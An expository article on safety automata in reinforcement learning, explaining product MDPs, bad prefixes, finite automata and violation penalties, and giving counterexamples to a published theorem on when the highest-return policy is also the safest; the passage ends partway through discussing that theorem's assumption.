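# Safety automata in reinforcement learning: tracking rule violations and penalising them in the reward

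## Background: rewards, policies and safety rules about the past

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A designer who also wants the agent to follow a safety rule has to build that rule into the training. One way is to run a safety automaton, a small machine with a fixed number of internal states, beside the agent. At every step, the automaton reads a short description of the agent's situation and updates its own state, which records, for example, whether the agent has already broken the rule. From the moment the agent breaks the rule, it receives a penalty in place of its usual reward.

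Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) called such a machine a "safeguard" in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, and tried it on a grid game, a shooter game and the fine-tuning of a language model. The ideas behind it are much older. The theory of finite automata dates from the 1950s, and in the 1980s computer scientists trying to prove programs correct worked out what makes a rule a safety rule. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use the same sort of machine in *RECREG* to decide when to override an agent's actions.

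### States, policies and returns

The standard model of an agent's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a table of probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each giving the chance that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function assigns a number to each move. In a grid game, the state might be the agent's square, the actions might be the four directions, and the reward might be 10 points for reaching the exit and −1 for every other step. The agent starts without the table of probabilities and has only its moves and the rewards that follow them to learn from.

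A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to every action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to a single action in each state.

Comparing two policies takes a single score for each, and that score is the expected discounted return. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks rewards that come later: a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its face value. The return of one run is therefore

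r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent reaches the exit in three moves, with rewards of −1, −1 and 10. Its return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. A route two moves longer gives a reward of −1 four times and then 10, so its return is about 3.12. If the floor is slippery, and the agent completes the short route with probability 0.8 and slides onto the long one with probability 0.2, the expected return is 0.8 × 6.2 + 0.2 × 3.12, or about 5.58. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

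Discounting also shrinks delayed penalties. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 lowers the return by 10 if it comes on the first move, but by only about 1.2 if it comes twenty moves later.

By a standard theorem, an MDP with bounded rewards and finitely many actions has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The agent therefore needs no memory of the past, as long as the current state contains all the information relevant to its decision.

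### What the current position leaves out

That condition is called the Markov property, and it means that, given the present state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to what happens next. The designer must include enough information in the state for this to hold. For a thrown ball, position alone is not enough, because a ball at a given height may be going up or coming down. Adding velocity to the state makes the property hold, at least to a good approximation.

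Safety rules run into the same difficulty. In a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, one of the rules that Omi and colleagues use lets the agent touch lava only after it has collected wood and then gone to a workbench, for instance to build a bridge. Suppose a corridor has four squares which hold, from left to right, a workbench, a pile of wood, a pool of lava and the exit. The agent starts on the wood, picks it up, and can step left or right. Its state is the square it stands on. To follow the rule and leave, it should go left to the workbench, then right across the wood square and the lava to the exit, which takes four moves. The agent is therefore on the wood square twice, in the same state each time, but must go left the first time and right the second.

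A policy that depends only on the square cannot do this. It must step right from the wood square with the same probability p on every visit. On the first visit there is no bridge, so the agent breaks the rule with probability p. With p = 0 it stays safe but never gets out. With p = 0.01 it stays safe in 99 runs out of 100, but on those runs it walks to the workbench and back an average of 100 times before stepping right, so it takes about 202 moves to do a job that can be done in four. Goodall and Belardinelli note that when a rule is more complex than "never do X", policies without memory may miss the required level of safety or perform worse than necessary.

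The reward function has the same problem. A step from the wood square onto the lava should incur a penalty on one run and not on another, but a reward function that depends only on the square and the action must give both steps the same reward. Rewards that depend on the past in this way are called non-Markovian. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only the requests and deliveries made at the current step, it does not determine whether bringing coffee earns a reward.

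The solution is to add the missing history to the state. If the designer of the corridor had included whether the bridge had been built, the problem would have been an ordinary MDP. *Rewarding Behaviors*, a 1996 planning paper, points out that a rich enough state space can always encode such rewards, but that designers often find it hard to work out by hand how much history to include. It presents an algorithm that takes rewards written in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always" and "eventually", and automatically constructs an equivalent MDP. A safety automaton similarly tracks the history needed for safety rules, and the agent learns from its own state and the automaton's state together.

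### Labels, traces and bad prefixes

Rules about lava and workbenches are easier to write, and to reuse on another map, if they do not mention particular squares, so the designer writes them in terms of labels. A label is a fact that a detector reports about the current state, such as "lava" or "wood". Several labels may hold at once, or none, so the automaton reads a set of labels at each step. With two possible labels there are four such sets, including the empty one. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that each state has one fixed set of labels. Omi and colleagues instead give each state a probability for every possible set, as when a self-driving car's sensors make it fairly but not completely certain that there is a pedestrian ahead.

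The sequence of labels along a run is its trace. In the corridor, the careful run produces the trace wood, workbench, wood, lava, exit. A reckless run straight across produces wood, lava, exit. The bridge rule permits the first trace and forbids the second, based only on the labels and their order.

For some rules, every violation can be detected at a definite moment. The formal definition uses infinite traces. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define a bad prefix as a finite sequence that no infinite continuation can turn into a permitted trace. A safety property is a rule for which every forbidden trace begins with a bad prefix. On the reckless run, "wood" alone is not a bad prefix, because the agent could still go to the workbench. "Wood, lava" is a bad prefix, and so is every longer sequence that begins with it, because nothing the agent does afterwards can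 undo the violation.

The simplest case is "never touch lava", where the trace becomes bad when the label "lava" first appears and stays bad. No finite trace can break the rule "eventually reach the exit", because an agent that has wandered for a million steps may still reach the exit on the next one. A monitor that watches for violations of this rule would therefore never report one. Rules of this second type are called liveness properties. According to Alpern and Schneider's *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), the "bad thing" that a safety property forbids cannot be remedied once it has happened, whereas any partial run can still be extended to satisfy a liveness property.

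Many practical instructions combine liveness and safety properties. For example, "Reach the exit without touching lava" combines the liveness property of reaching the exit with the safety property of avoiding lava. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property a deterministic Büchi automaton (a machine for reading infinite sequences) can specify can be split this way. In reinforcement learning, it is natural to use the ordinary task reward for reaching the exit and the safety automaton for avoiding lava. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Reach the exit within 50 moves" is a safety property because an agent that hasn't reached the exit after 50 moves has already broken the rule.

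The definition of a bad prefix considers every possible continuation of the label sequence, including those that the physics of the environment would never allow. Suppose the agent has stepped onto an icy slope that ends in lava and cannot stop. It will reach the lava, but it has not yet produced a bad prefix, because the definition still counts continuations with no lava in them. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore separate states that already count as unsafe from states that carry a high risk of leading to unsafe ones. They measure a policy by its safety probability, the chance that it never produces a bad prefix. The memoryless corridor policy with p = 0.01 has a safety probability of 0.99.

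### Finite automata

Detecting a bad prefix requires a device that reads the trace one step at a time and keeps whatever it needs from the past. The simplest such device is the deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state; an alphabet of symbols it can read; a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol; and a chosen subset of states that count as a "yes". Rabin and Scott set out this definition in their 1959 paper *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*. Their machines keep no copy of what they have read, so the current state is their only memory.

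The rule "never touch lava" needs only two states, "clean" and "violated". The machine starts in "clean" and stays there until the labels it reads include "lava", then moves to "violated". From there, every symbol leads back to "violated". Katoen (2019), in *Verifying Regular Properties*, gives the matching pattern for the bad prefixes of any rule of the form "this condition always holds": any number of steps at which the condition holds, then one step at which it fails, then anything at all. These three parts correspond to the loop on "clean", the move to "violated" and the loop on "violated".

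The bridge rule needs four states: "no wood", "wood", "bridge" and "violated". Wood moves the machine from "no wood" to "wood", and the workbench moves it from "wood" to "bridge". Lava moves it from "no wood" or "wood" to "violated", but changes nothing in "bridge". On the careful run through the corridor, the machine goes to "wood", then "bridge", and stays there. On the reckless run, it goes to "wood" and then "violated". The machine is in "wood" the first time the agent stands on the wood square and in "bridge" the second time, so its state supplies the information missing from the agent's position.

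The literature uses two opposite conventions for the "yes", or accepting, states. Goodall and Belardinelli build a machine that accepts bad prefixes, so "yes" means that the agent has broken the rule. Omi and colleagues treat the safe states as accepting, and a violation takes the machine to states from which it can never return to them. Under either convention, a "violating state" is one that a bad prefix leads to and from which the machine cannot return to a safe state.

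Rabin and Scott give an exact test for which rules a finite automaton can handle, in a theorem they credit to Anil Nerode. Two histories belong to the same class if every possible continuation leads to the same verdict for both, so a monitor does not need to distinguish them. A finite automaton can recognise a set of sequences exactly when the number of classes is finite. The rule "never touch lava" has two classes, histories with lava in them and histories without, and the bridge rule has four. Katoen gives the example of a traffic-light rule that a yellow light must come immediately before every red one. Three states are enough for this rule, two to record whether the last light was yellow and one for violations.

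Katoen's example of a safety property that no finite automaton can check is that a vending machine must never have dispensed more drinks than customers have inserted coins. This is a safety property because every violation happens at a definite moment. To detect violations, an automaton must distinguish a history with five unspent coins from one with six, because dispensing six more drinks breaks the rule only in the first case. The same holds for 500 coins and 501, and so on without limit, so the automaton would need infinitely many states. Finite automata therefore recognise exactly those safety rules that a fixed, finite memory can check, which are called regular safety properties. In practice, a cap often solves the problem. If the vending machine accepts no more coins once it holds credit for 50 drinks, 52 states are enough: one for each balance from 0 to 50, and one for a violation.

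A finite memory can still be very large. Kupferman and Vardi showed that an automaton that recognises all the bad prefixes of a rule written in temporal logic can, in the worst case, be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The lava and bridge rules need far smaller automata, and Omi and colleagues design their safeguards by hand.

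## How the automaton runs beside the environment and sets the reward

An automaton for a rule such as "no lava before the bridge" is a table of states and transitions. To use it in training, a program must advance it once per time step, pass its current state to the agent, and penalise violations in the reward.

### One time step

Suppose the environment is in state s and the automaton is in state q. In the scheme of Omi and colleagues, one step of training goes as follows:

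1. The agent looks at both s and q and chooses an action a.
2. The environment moves to a new state s′ and pays the task reward, which is the ordinary reward for the job.
3. A detector reports ℓ′, the set of labels that hold in s′.
4. The automaton moves to q′ = δ(q, ℓ′), where δ is its transition function.
5. If q′ is a violating state, the agent receives the violation penalty, a fixed low number, in place of the task reward. Otherwise it keeps the task reward.
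6. The learning algorithm adjusts its estimates, and the next step starts from s′ and q′.

The automaton reads the labels of the state the agent has just reached, so the penalty arrives on the same step as the violation. Other papers time the reading differently. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) attaches labels to the whole move from s to s′, so a rule can also refer to the action. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) uses the labels of the state the agent is leaving, which puts the automaton one step behind.

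In Omi and colleagues' definition of the combined process, the automaton begins in its initial state and reads labels only from the agent's first move onwards, so it skips the labels of the square where the agent begins. In the corridor example, that square holds the wood. The automaton would still be in "no wood" at the workbench and would move to "wood" only when the agent came back across the wood square. It would then record a violation at the lava, although the agent had followed the rule. When Goodall and Belardinelli compute the safety probability, they avoid this by letting the automaton read the first state's labels before the first action.

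### The product MDP

An agent that sees both s and q is in effect acting in a larger world, whose states are the pairs (s, q). This larger decision process is the product MDP. It has the same actions as the original. If every environment state s′ has one fixed set of labels L(s′), its transition probabilities are

P⊗((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The automaton adds no chance of its own, because each set of labels sends it to exactly one next state.

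Omi and colleagues also allow the labels to be random. Let Λ(ℓ′ | s′) be the probability that the detector reports the set ℓ′ in state s′. Several sets of labels may send the automaton from q to the same q′, so their probabilities have to be added up:

P⊗((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) × Σ Λ(ℓ′ | s′), where the sum runs over every ℓ′ with δ(q, ℓ′) = q′.

Suppose the automaton is in "no wood" and the agent steps onto a square where the detector reports nothing with probability 0.5, a workbench with probability 0.3 and lava with probability 0.2. An empty report and a workbench both leave the automaton in "no wood", so it stays there with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The formula in Omi and colleagues' paper uses the probability of a single label set instead of summing over all the sets that lead to the same automaton state. It would give 0.5 or 0.3, depending on the set chosen, and the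 probabilities of the possible next pairs would no longer add up to 1. This error does not affect training, because a program that draws labels and moves the automaton step by step produces the right frequencies without using the formula.

The pair (s, q) has the Markov property. Suppose a history ends in (s, q) and the agent chooses action a. Because the environment is an MDP, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), whatever happened earlier. The proof needs only one extra assumption, that the detector draws its labels afresh at each step. Given s′, it then reports ℓ′ with probability Λ(ℓ′ | s′), regardless of the earlier history. The next automaton state q′ depends only on q and ℓ′. Multiplying these probabilities and summing over the label sets that lead to q′ gives the formula above, which depends on the history only through s and q. The reward depends only on the current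 move and q′, so it is Markovian too.

The standard theorem about MDPs therefore applies to the pairs, so some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current pair. In the original environment, this policy depends on the past, but only through the automaton state. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023) call it a finite-memory policy in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*. For the bridge rule, the four automaton states take two bits of memory.

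The product also makes it easier to calculate how safe a policy is. Goodall and Belardinelli show that the safety probability equals 1 minus the probability that the agent ever reaches a pair with a violating automaton state. Their proof relies on the automaton being deterministic, so that each path through the environment corresponds to exactly one path through the pairs. The two paths have the same probability, and the environment path breaks the rule exactly when the path through the pairs enters a violating state. This reduces a question about infinite histories to one about reaching a set of states, which standard algorithms can answer in time polynomial in the number of pairs when the transition probabilities are known.

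### The bridge rule on a grid

This example uses a 10 by 10 grid, with each square written as (column, row). The agent starts at (1, 1). There is wood at (2, 1) and a workbench at (2, 2). Lava fills column 3, and the exit is beyond it at (4, 2). The rule and its four-state automaton are the same as in the corridor. Each move earns a task reward of −1, except that reaching the exit earns 10 and ends the run. The violation penalty is −10.

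The shortest way out takes four moves, three to the right and one up. The upward move can come first, second, third or last, so there are four such routes. All four earn the same task reward, so an agent without the automaton has no reason to prefer any of them. Only the route that moves up second obeys the rule. The table compares it with the route that moves up last.

| Move | Safe route | Automaton | Reward | Unsafe route | Automaton | Reward |
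|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | no wood | | (1, 1) | no wood | |
| 1 | (2, 1), wood | wood | −1 | (2, 1), wood | wood | −1 |
| 2 | (2, 2), workbench | bridge | −1 | (3, 1), lava | violated | −10 |
| 3 | (3, 2), lava | bridge | −1 | (4, 1) | violated | −10 |
| 4 | (4, 2), exit | bridge | 10 | (4, 2), exit | violated | −10 |

With γ = 0.9, the safe route has a return of about 4.58 and the unsafe route about −25.39. An agent that goes up first reaches the workbench without wood, so the automaton stays in "no wood" and the agent also breaks the rule at the lava.

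The product MDP has 100 × 4 = 400 pairs, and 100 of them are violating, one for each square. Many of the other 300 can never occur. For example, the agent cannot be on the wood square while the automaton is in "no wood", and it cannot be beyond the lava while the automaton is in "no wood" or "wood". Only 238 pairs are reachable, including violating ones.

To track this product, the learning program needs only the automaton's current state and its transition table, which has 32 entries, one for each combination of a state and a set of the labels "wood", "workbench" and "lava". Hasanbeig and colleagues call this "on-the-fly" tracking, and Omi and colleagues call their product "fictitious" because nobody has to write it down. A complete table of the product's transition probabilities, with four actions, would have 400 × 4 × 400 = 640,000 entries, nearly all of them zero. The agent still has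 to store what it learns. If it keeps a table of values, the table may grow to 1,600 entries, one for each combination of a pair and an action, but it needs rows only for pairs the agent has visited.

Planning programs work from a written model of the environment, so in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (2018), Camacho, Chen and colleagues write the automata into that model. They split each time step into three smaller steps, which take the action, update the automata and give the reward. Because this makes the run three times as long, they replace the discount factor γ with its cube root, so that three small steps discount as much as one original step.

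An agent that uses a neural network instead of a table needs the automaton state as part of its input. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the network a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the current automaton state. Hasanbeig and colleagues train a separate network for each automaton state. Goodall and Belardinelli's version of RECREG for video input omits the automaton state because its recurrent network keeps a summary of the past. That network learns to predict the costs assigned to violations, so it must learn which parts of the past matter.

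### The reward rule and its variants

In symbols, the rule that Omi and colleagues use is

reward = r_N if q′ is a violating state, and r_M otherwise,

where r_N is the violation penalty and r_M is the task reward. The penalty replaces the task reward, so after a violation the agent can no longer earn anything by reaching the exit. It also comes at every later step, because the automaton never leaves the violating states.

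Other authors treat the time after a violation differently. The table shows several possible rules for this period, applied to the unsafe route on the grid, again with γ = 0.9.

| Rule after the violation | Rewards on the route | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −1, −1, −1, 10 | 4.58 |
| −10 replaces the task reward at every later step | −1, −10, −10, −10 | −25.39 |
| A single −10, and the run ends | −1, −10 | −10.00 |
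| Reward fixed at 0 for the rest of the run | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −1.00 |
| 10 subtracted once, and the task goes on | −1, −11, −1, 10 | −4.42 |

The same penalty can therefore have very different effects depending on whether the agent receives it once or at every step after a violation. If the run never ended, a penalty of −10 at every step with a discount factor of 0.9 would add up to −10 / (1 − 0.9) = −100, counted from the moment of the violation. A designer who prefers to end the run at once would need a single penalty of −100 to match it. In a run of fixed length, repeated penalties also punish early violations more than late ones, because an agent that touches lava on its last move receives the penalty only once.

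Ending the run when the agent breaks the rule saves training time, since the agent then has nothing more to gain or to learn about the task. The tabular algorithm of Hasanbeig and colleagues ends episodes this way but adds no penalty. Its rewards are positive for progress and zero otherwise, so an agent that breaks the rule loses only the rewards it would have earned later. Toro Icarte and colleagues do the same with an office robot that delivers coffee. If the robot steps on a decoration, the run ends without reward.

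In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) fix the reward at zero or a negative number for the rest of the run once a violation occurs. They do this partly to handle hazards that do not stop the agent. A self-driving car that runs a red light keeps driving, and it should not be able to make up for the offence by driving well afterwards. If the environment ends the run, the agent receives the fixed reward once.

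A value of zero works only if the task never gives a negative reward. On the grid, where each ordinary move gives a reward of −1, an agent that cannot find the exit would be better off touching the lava, because it would then stop losing reward. Ending the run without a penalty creates the same incentive. The monitors of Adalat and Belardinelli score how far a goal has been met on a scale from 0 to 1, so zero is the lowest possible score.

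Quint and colleagues keep the penalty c separate from the task reward r, and in some of their experiments train the agent on r − λc, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Their automata can register the same kind of violation repeatedly. For example, one rule forbids "dithering", which means moving left, right, left and right in immediate succession, or the reverse. The automaton registers a violation each time the agent completes this pattern. This makes sense for a bad habit, where ten lapses are worse than one. It is less suitable for a rule like the bridge rule, because the agent can break the rule, receive one penalty and still collect the reward at the exit.

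### Which automaton states should bring a penalty

The reward rule depends on a correct list of violating states. Omi and colleagues penalise the agent in every "rejecting sink component", which they define as a set of states in which each state can reach every other, none is an accepting (safe) state, and no larger set of mutually reachable states contains the component. This definition is incomplete because it does not rule out transitions that lead out of the component. The automaton could therefore become accepting again after entering one, contrary to what they conclude.

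An automaton for the task "collect a key" starts in the non-accepting state "no key", stays there until the agent finds a key, and then moves permanently to the accepting state "key". The state "no key" meets all three conditions. Taken literally, the definition would therefore penalise the agent from its first step, although the agent has done nothing wrong and can still succeed.

The same three conditions appear in the 2023 paper by Hasanbeig and colleagues, which shares a lead author with the safeguard paper. Read literally, they would make the automaton's starting state a sink in one of that paper's examples, the task of visiting a, then b, then c. The algorithm stops an episode on entering a sink, so every episode would end before the first move. The intended meaning is clearly a component that the automaton cannot leave, and Shao and Kwiatkowska include this condition in their definition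 of a sink. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, call an automaton "successor-closed" if every transition from an accepting state leads to another accepting state. The violating states of a safeguard need the same property. Omitting the condition does no harm for the bridge rule, because "violated" is the only non-accepting state and every label set leads from it back to itself.

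A simpler definition avoids the problem by calling a state violating if the automaton cannot reach any safe state from it. This also covers automata that pass through several states after a violation, for example to record that an alarm has gone off. These states do not need to be reachable from one another.

Before applying any such definition, a programmer has to check whether "accepting" states in the automaton are violations or safe states. Quint and colleagues use the word for violations, while *Pure-Past Action Masking*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, describes safety automata whose accepting states are the safe ones. An agent trained with the wrong convention would receive the penalty for as long as it obeyed the rule.

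A finite automaton can track only rules that need a finite memory, so Omi and colleagues overstate their method when they write that safety rules can be "arbitrarily complex". Toro Icarte and colleagues state the same limit for reward machines, their automata for specifying rewards. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) removes this limit by adding counters to the machine. A reward machine is the special case in which the counters never change. The environment state, the machine state and the counter values together still have the Markov property, but there may be infinitely many combinations.

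### How many states a rule needs

Even finite memory makes the product larger, because every automaton state adds another copy of the environment. Deadlines are a common reason for large automata. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers. Goodall and Belardinelli train an agent under the rule that it must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Their automaton has 31 states because it has to track how much time is left. A second diver doesn't require a second clock, since the older deadline always runs out first and surfacing meets both. Another of their Seaquest rules needs only five states, although it combines three conditions. The submarine may surface only with a diver on board, and it must not run out of oxygen or be hit by an enemy.

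On the 10 by 10 grid, a 31-state automaton would make 3,100 pairs of grid cell and automaton state. Tabular Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, is guaranteed to find the best policy only if it keeps trying every action in every state. Larger automata therefore require more training and memory.

Tracking several rules at once multiplies the number of states. Two rules with three safe states each have nine safe combinations, and one shared "violated" state brings the total to ten. With ten such rules, the combined automaton has 3¹⁰ + 1 = 59,050 states. A program can avoid building it by running the ten small automata side by side, but the agent still has to learn what to do in every combination it encounters.

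Automatic translation from temporal logic can produce even larger automata. Kupferman and Vardi found that their size is doubly exponential in the worst case. Hasanbeig and colleagues use a more compact type of automaton, whose size is only singly exponential for part of temporal logic.

Varricchione and colleagues reduce the overhead by writing rules about the past instead of the future. A program can check whether a statement about the past is true now using only the current labels and the truth values of the statement's parts one step earlier. For the bridge rule, it only has to remember two yes-or-no facts: whether the agent has had wood, and whether it has been at the workbench since. The number of facts grows only linearly with the length of the rule, which helps when they are inputs to a neural network. The benefit is smaller for an agent that uses a table of values, because k facts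 can still have up to 2^k combinations.

### Learning about every automaton state from one step

Training does not have to slow down in proportion to the size of the automaton, because a single move can teach the agent something about every automaton state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines. The agent moves from s to s′ by action a, and the detector reports ℓ′. The program then works out what would have happened to the automaton and the reward if the automaton had been in some other state. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes out the resulting set of experiences. In the notation used here, it contains

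(s, q̄, a, r̄, s′, δ(q̄, ℓ′)) for every automaton state q̄,

where r̄ is the reward that the agent would have received from q̄.

Suppose the agent is on the plain square (2, 5) of the grid, has no wood, and steps right onto the lava at (3, 5). It receives the penalty of −10. From "wood" or "violated", the same move would also have led to "violated" and a reward of −10. From "bridge", the automaton would have stayed where it was, and the agent would have received the ordinary −1. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each pair, and after every move it shifts the estimate part of the way towards

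r + γ × (the best estimate available in the next pair).

If all estimates start at 0 and each update moves the estimate halfway to its target, this one move lowers the estimate for stepping right to −5 in "no wood", "wood" and "violated", but only to −0.5 in "bridge". The agent has learned something about crossing by the bridge before building one. The program needs to record the task reward of −1, even though the agent received −10 instead.

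The method needs a learning algorithm that can learn from moves its current policy did not make. Q-learning can, and Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy when it uses these extra experiences. The extra updates take more computation, since the algorithm makes one update per automaton state after each move, or 31 updates under the diver rule.

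The extra experiences are correct only if the automaton state doesn't affect how the environment behaves. The bridge rule could easily break this condition. If lava kills a game character without a bridge but a character with one can walk across, the agent can't learn what happens in "bridge" from a death on the lava. Corazza and colleagues study environments whose dynamics depend on the past. In their main example, a patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, and then tend to improve. An automaton keeps track of the visits. Moves made before the change can update values only for automaton states that come before it, and moves made after the change can update values only for states that come after it.

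Omi and colleagues share information between automaton states more crudely. When the agent first reaches a new automaton state, its starting values are an average of its values in the automaton states that lead there. On the grid, an agent that has just built the bridge would start with low values for stepping onto lava, taken from "wood" and "no wood", and would have to unlearn them. This method is cautious and doesn't require computing rewards the agent has not received. Counterfactual experiences avoid the unlearning because they use the reward that the rule gives in "bridge".

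### Where the construction came from

The product of an environment and a record of its past began in planning, with *Rewarding Behaviors* in 1996. Camacho and colleagues point out that the paper's method of building states tended to produce far too many. Later planners, in 1997 and 2006, used more compact models and searched only part of the state space. In 2018, Camacho and colleagues translated each reward formula into a finite automaton.

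Shao and Kwiatkowska credit Sadigh and colleagues with the first product of this kind for temporal logic in reinforcement learning, in 2014. In 2018, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening introduced logically constrained reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for progressing through an automaton that describes the whole task. Reward machines appeared the same year. In 2019, Quint and colleagues used automata that describe only what is forbidden and feed a separate cost.

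The 2024 safeguard takes its product of automaton and environment, and its definition of a sink, from logically constrained learning. It penalises violations instead of rewarding progress, and the agent learns the task from the environment's own reward. It also introduces a sequence of safeguards that begins with simple prohibitions and adds exceptions as the agent learns. Since then, Adalat and Belardinelli have built monitors that measure both how well the agent is meeting a goal and whether it has broken a rule. In 2026, Corazza and colleagues had the agent infer the automaton from its own experience.

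## When the highest-scoring policy is also the safest

A violation penalty should make the policy with the highest expected return a safe one. In Theorem 15, Omi and colleagues assume only that some safe policy lets the agent reach a desired state without breaking the rule. They state that, with any violation penalty r_N below the task reward r_M, a policy that maximises the expected discounted return in the product MDP also maximises the safety probability.

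The theorem is false as stated, although a narrower version is true. Two examples with only two actions each refute it. If it were true as stated, a designer would never have to work out how large the penalty needs to be. With task rewards of 0 and 1, a penalty of −0.001 would be enough.

### The faulty step in the proof

The proof starts from the safest policy. If its safety probability is above zero, the agent can settle into a group of states that contains no violating state. That is correct, but the rest of the argument doesn't use it. The main argument begins at equation 10, which splits the expected return V of a policy into two parts:

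V = (average return of safe runs) × Pr(safe) + (average return of violating runs) × Pr(violation)

This holds for every policy. Equation 11 then puts a constant in place of each average:

V = r_M/(1 − γ) × Pr(safe) + r_N/(1 − γ) × Pr(violation)

The rest is algebra. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

V = (r_M − r_N)/(1 − γ) × Pr(safe) + r_N/(1 − γ).

Since r_M is greater than r_N, the coefficient of Pr(safe) is positive, so the policy with the highest return must also have the highest safety probability.

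Both constants in equation 11 are wrong in general. The first, r_M/(1 − γ), is the return of a run that earns the same reward r_M at every step forever. But r_M is the task reward, which can change from step to step, as it does on the grid when the agent reaches the exit, so safe runs can have very different returns. The second, r_N/(1 − γ), is the return of a run that incurs the penalty from its first step. An agent that breaks the rule on its fiftieth move has already collected 49 task rewards, and discounting shrinks the penalties that follow.

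### A risky action that pays better

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the violation penalty is −1 per step. The agent chooses once between "Stay" and "Cross", and the task then continues forever. "Stay" gives a reward of 0 at every step and never breaks the rule. "Cross" breaks the rule immediately with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives a reward of 1 at every step with no further risk. The penalty is below both task rewards, as the theorem requires.

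Stay is worth 0. A successful crossing is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and a failed one −10, so Cross is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The agent that maximises its return therefore crosses and is safe with probability 0.9, whereas Stay is safe with probability 1.

A larger penalty solves the problem here. With a penalty of r_N, Cross is worth 9 + r_N, so Stay scores higher once r_N is below −9. If crossing failed only one time in a hundred, r_N would have to be below −99.

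The proof does not use the theorem's assumption about "desired states", which the example arguably breaks because an agent that stays put never reaches one. The example can also be adapted to meet the assumption. If the safe action is a slow road to the same destination, with a reward of 0.5 per step, its value is 5, which is still less than 8.

*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in a scheme that scores each run by how wide a margin it meets a specification by. A policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin and occasionally fails can outscore one that always succeeds narrowly. The paper does give a weaker guarantee. If violating runs never score above zero, the probability of meeting the specification is at least the average score divided by the highest score that any run can have. The same bound applies to the crossing example, where the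 highest possible return is 10. Cross has an average return of 8, so its safety probability must be at least 0.8, and it is 0.9. The bound for Stay is 0, although its safety probability is 1. A high return is therefore some evidence that a policy is safe, but a low return isn't evidence that it is unsafe.

### A violation that comes late

In the second example, the task reward is always 0, so it gives the agent no reason to break the rule. The discount factor and penalty are the same as before. "Gamble" breaks the rule immediately with probability 0.5 and is otherwise safe for ever. "Delay" is safe for 50 steps, after which the agent is certain to break the rule.

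Gamble is worth 0.5 × (−10) = −5. Delay is worth −10 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about −0.05. The agent therefore picks Delay, even though its safety probability is 0 and Gamble's is 0.5.

Increasing the penalty does not change which policy scores higher, because it multiplies both values by the same number. At −1,000 per step, Gamble is worth −5,000 and Delay about −52. Raising the discount factor makes Gamble score higher once γ⁵⁰ is greater than 0.5, which requires γ above about 0.986. But if the violation came after 500 steps, γ would have to be above 0.9986, and no discount factor below 1 is high enough for every delay.

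*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) points out that a discounted safety score is the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time, where the run has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step. The discounted penalty can be pictured the same way. At γ = 0.9, the run lasts ten steps on average, and only about one in 200 runs gets past 50 steps. A policy that delays a violation that long looks very safe because the run has nearly always ended before the violation happens.

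A cleverer reward cannot always avoid this problem. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for some environments no discounted reward works unless the designer knows the transition probabilities. Their proof concerns rules of the form "eventually reach the goal", but they note that it carries over to safety.

The argument carries over to safety if Delay is replaced with "Loop", an action that takes the agent to a state where every step brings a violation with a small probability q. If q is exactly 0, Loop is surely safe and Gamble isn't, so a reward that always favours the safest policy must give Loop a strictly higher return. A discounted return changes smoothly with q, so Loop must also have the higher return when q is slightly above 0. But for any q above 0, an agent that loops forever eventually breaks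 the rule with probability 1, while Gamble stays safe half the time. The reward therefore favours the less safe action when q is positive but small enough. This holds even for rewards that depend on the agent's entire history, so adding states to the automaton cannot fix it.

In earlier work, Hasanbeig's group gave a fixed reward each time the automaton reached an accepting state. Alur and colleagues also report that, with a discount factor strictly below 1, the policy with the highest return under this scheme does not always have the best chance of satisfying the rule.

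### How to read the assumption

The theorem assumes that a safe policy exists (Assumption 12 in the paper). Read strictly, this means a policy that never breaks the rule, with a safety probability of 1, but a looser reading would allow any policy with a safety probability above 0.

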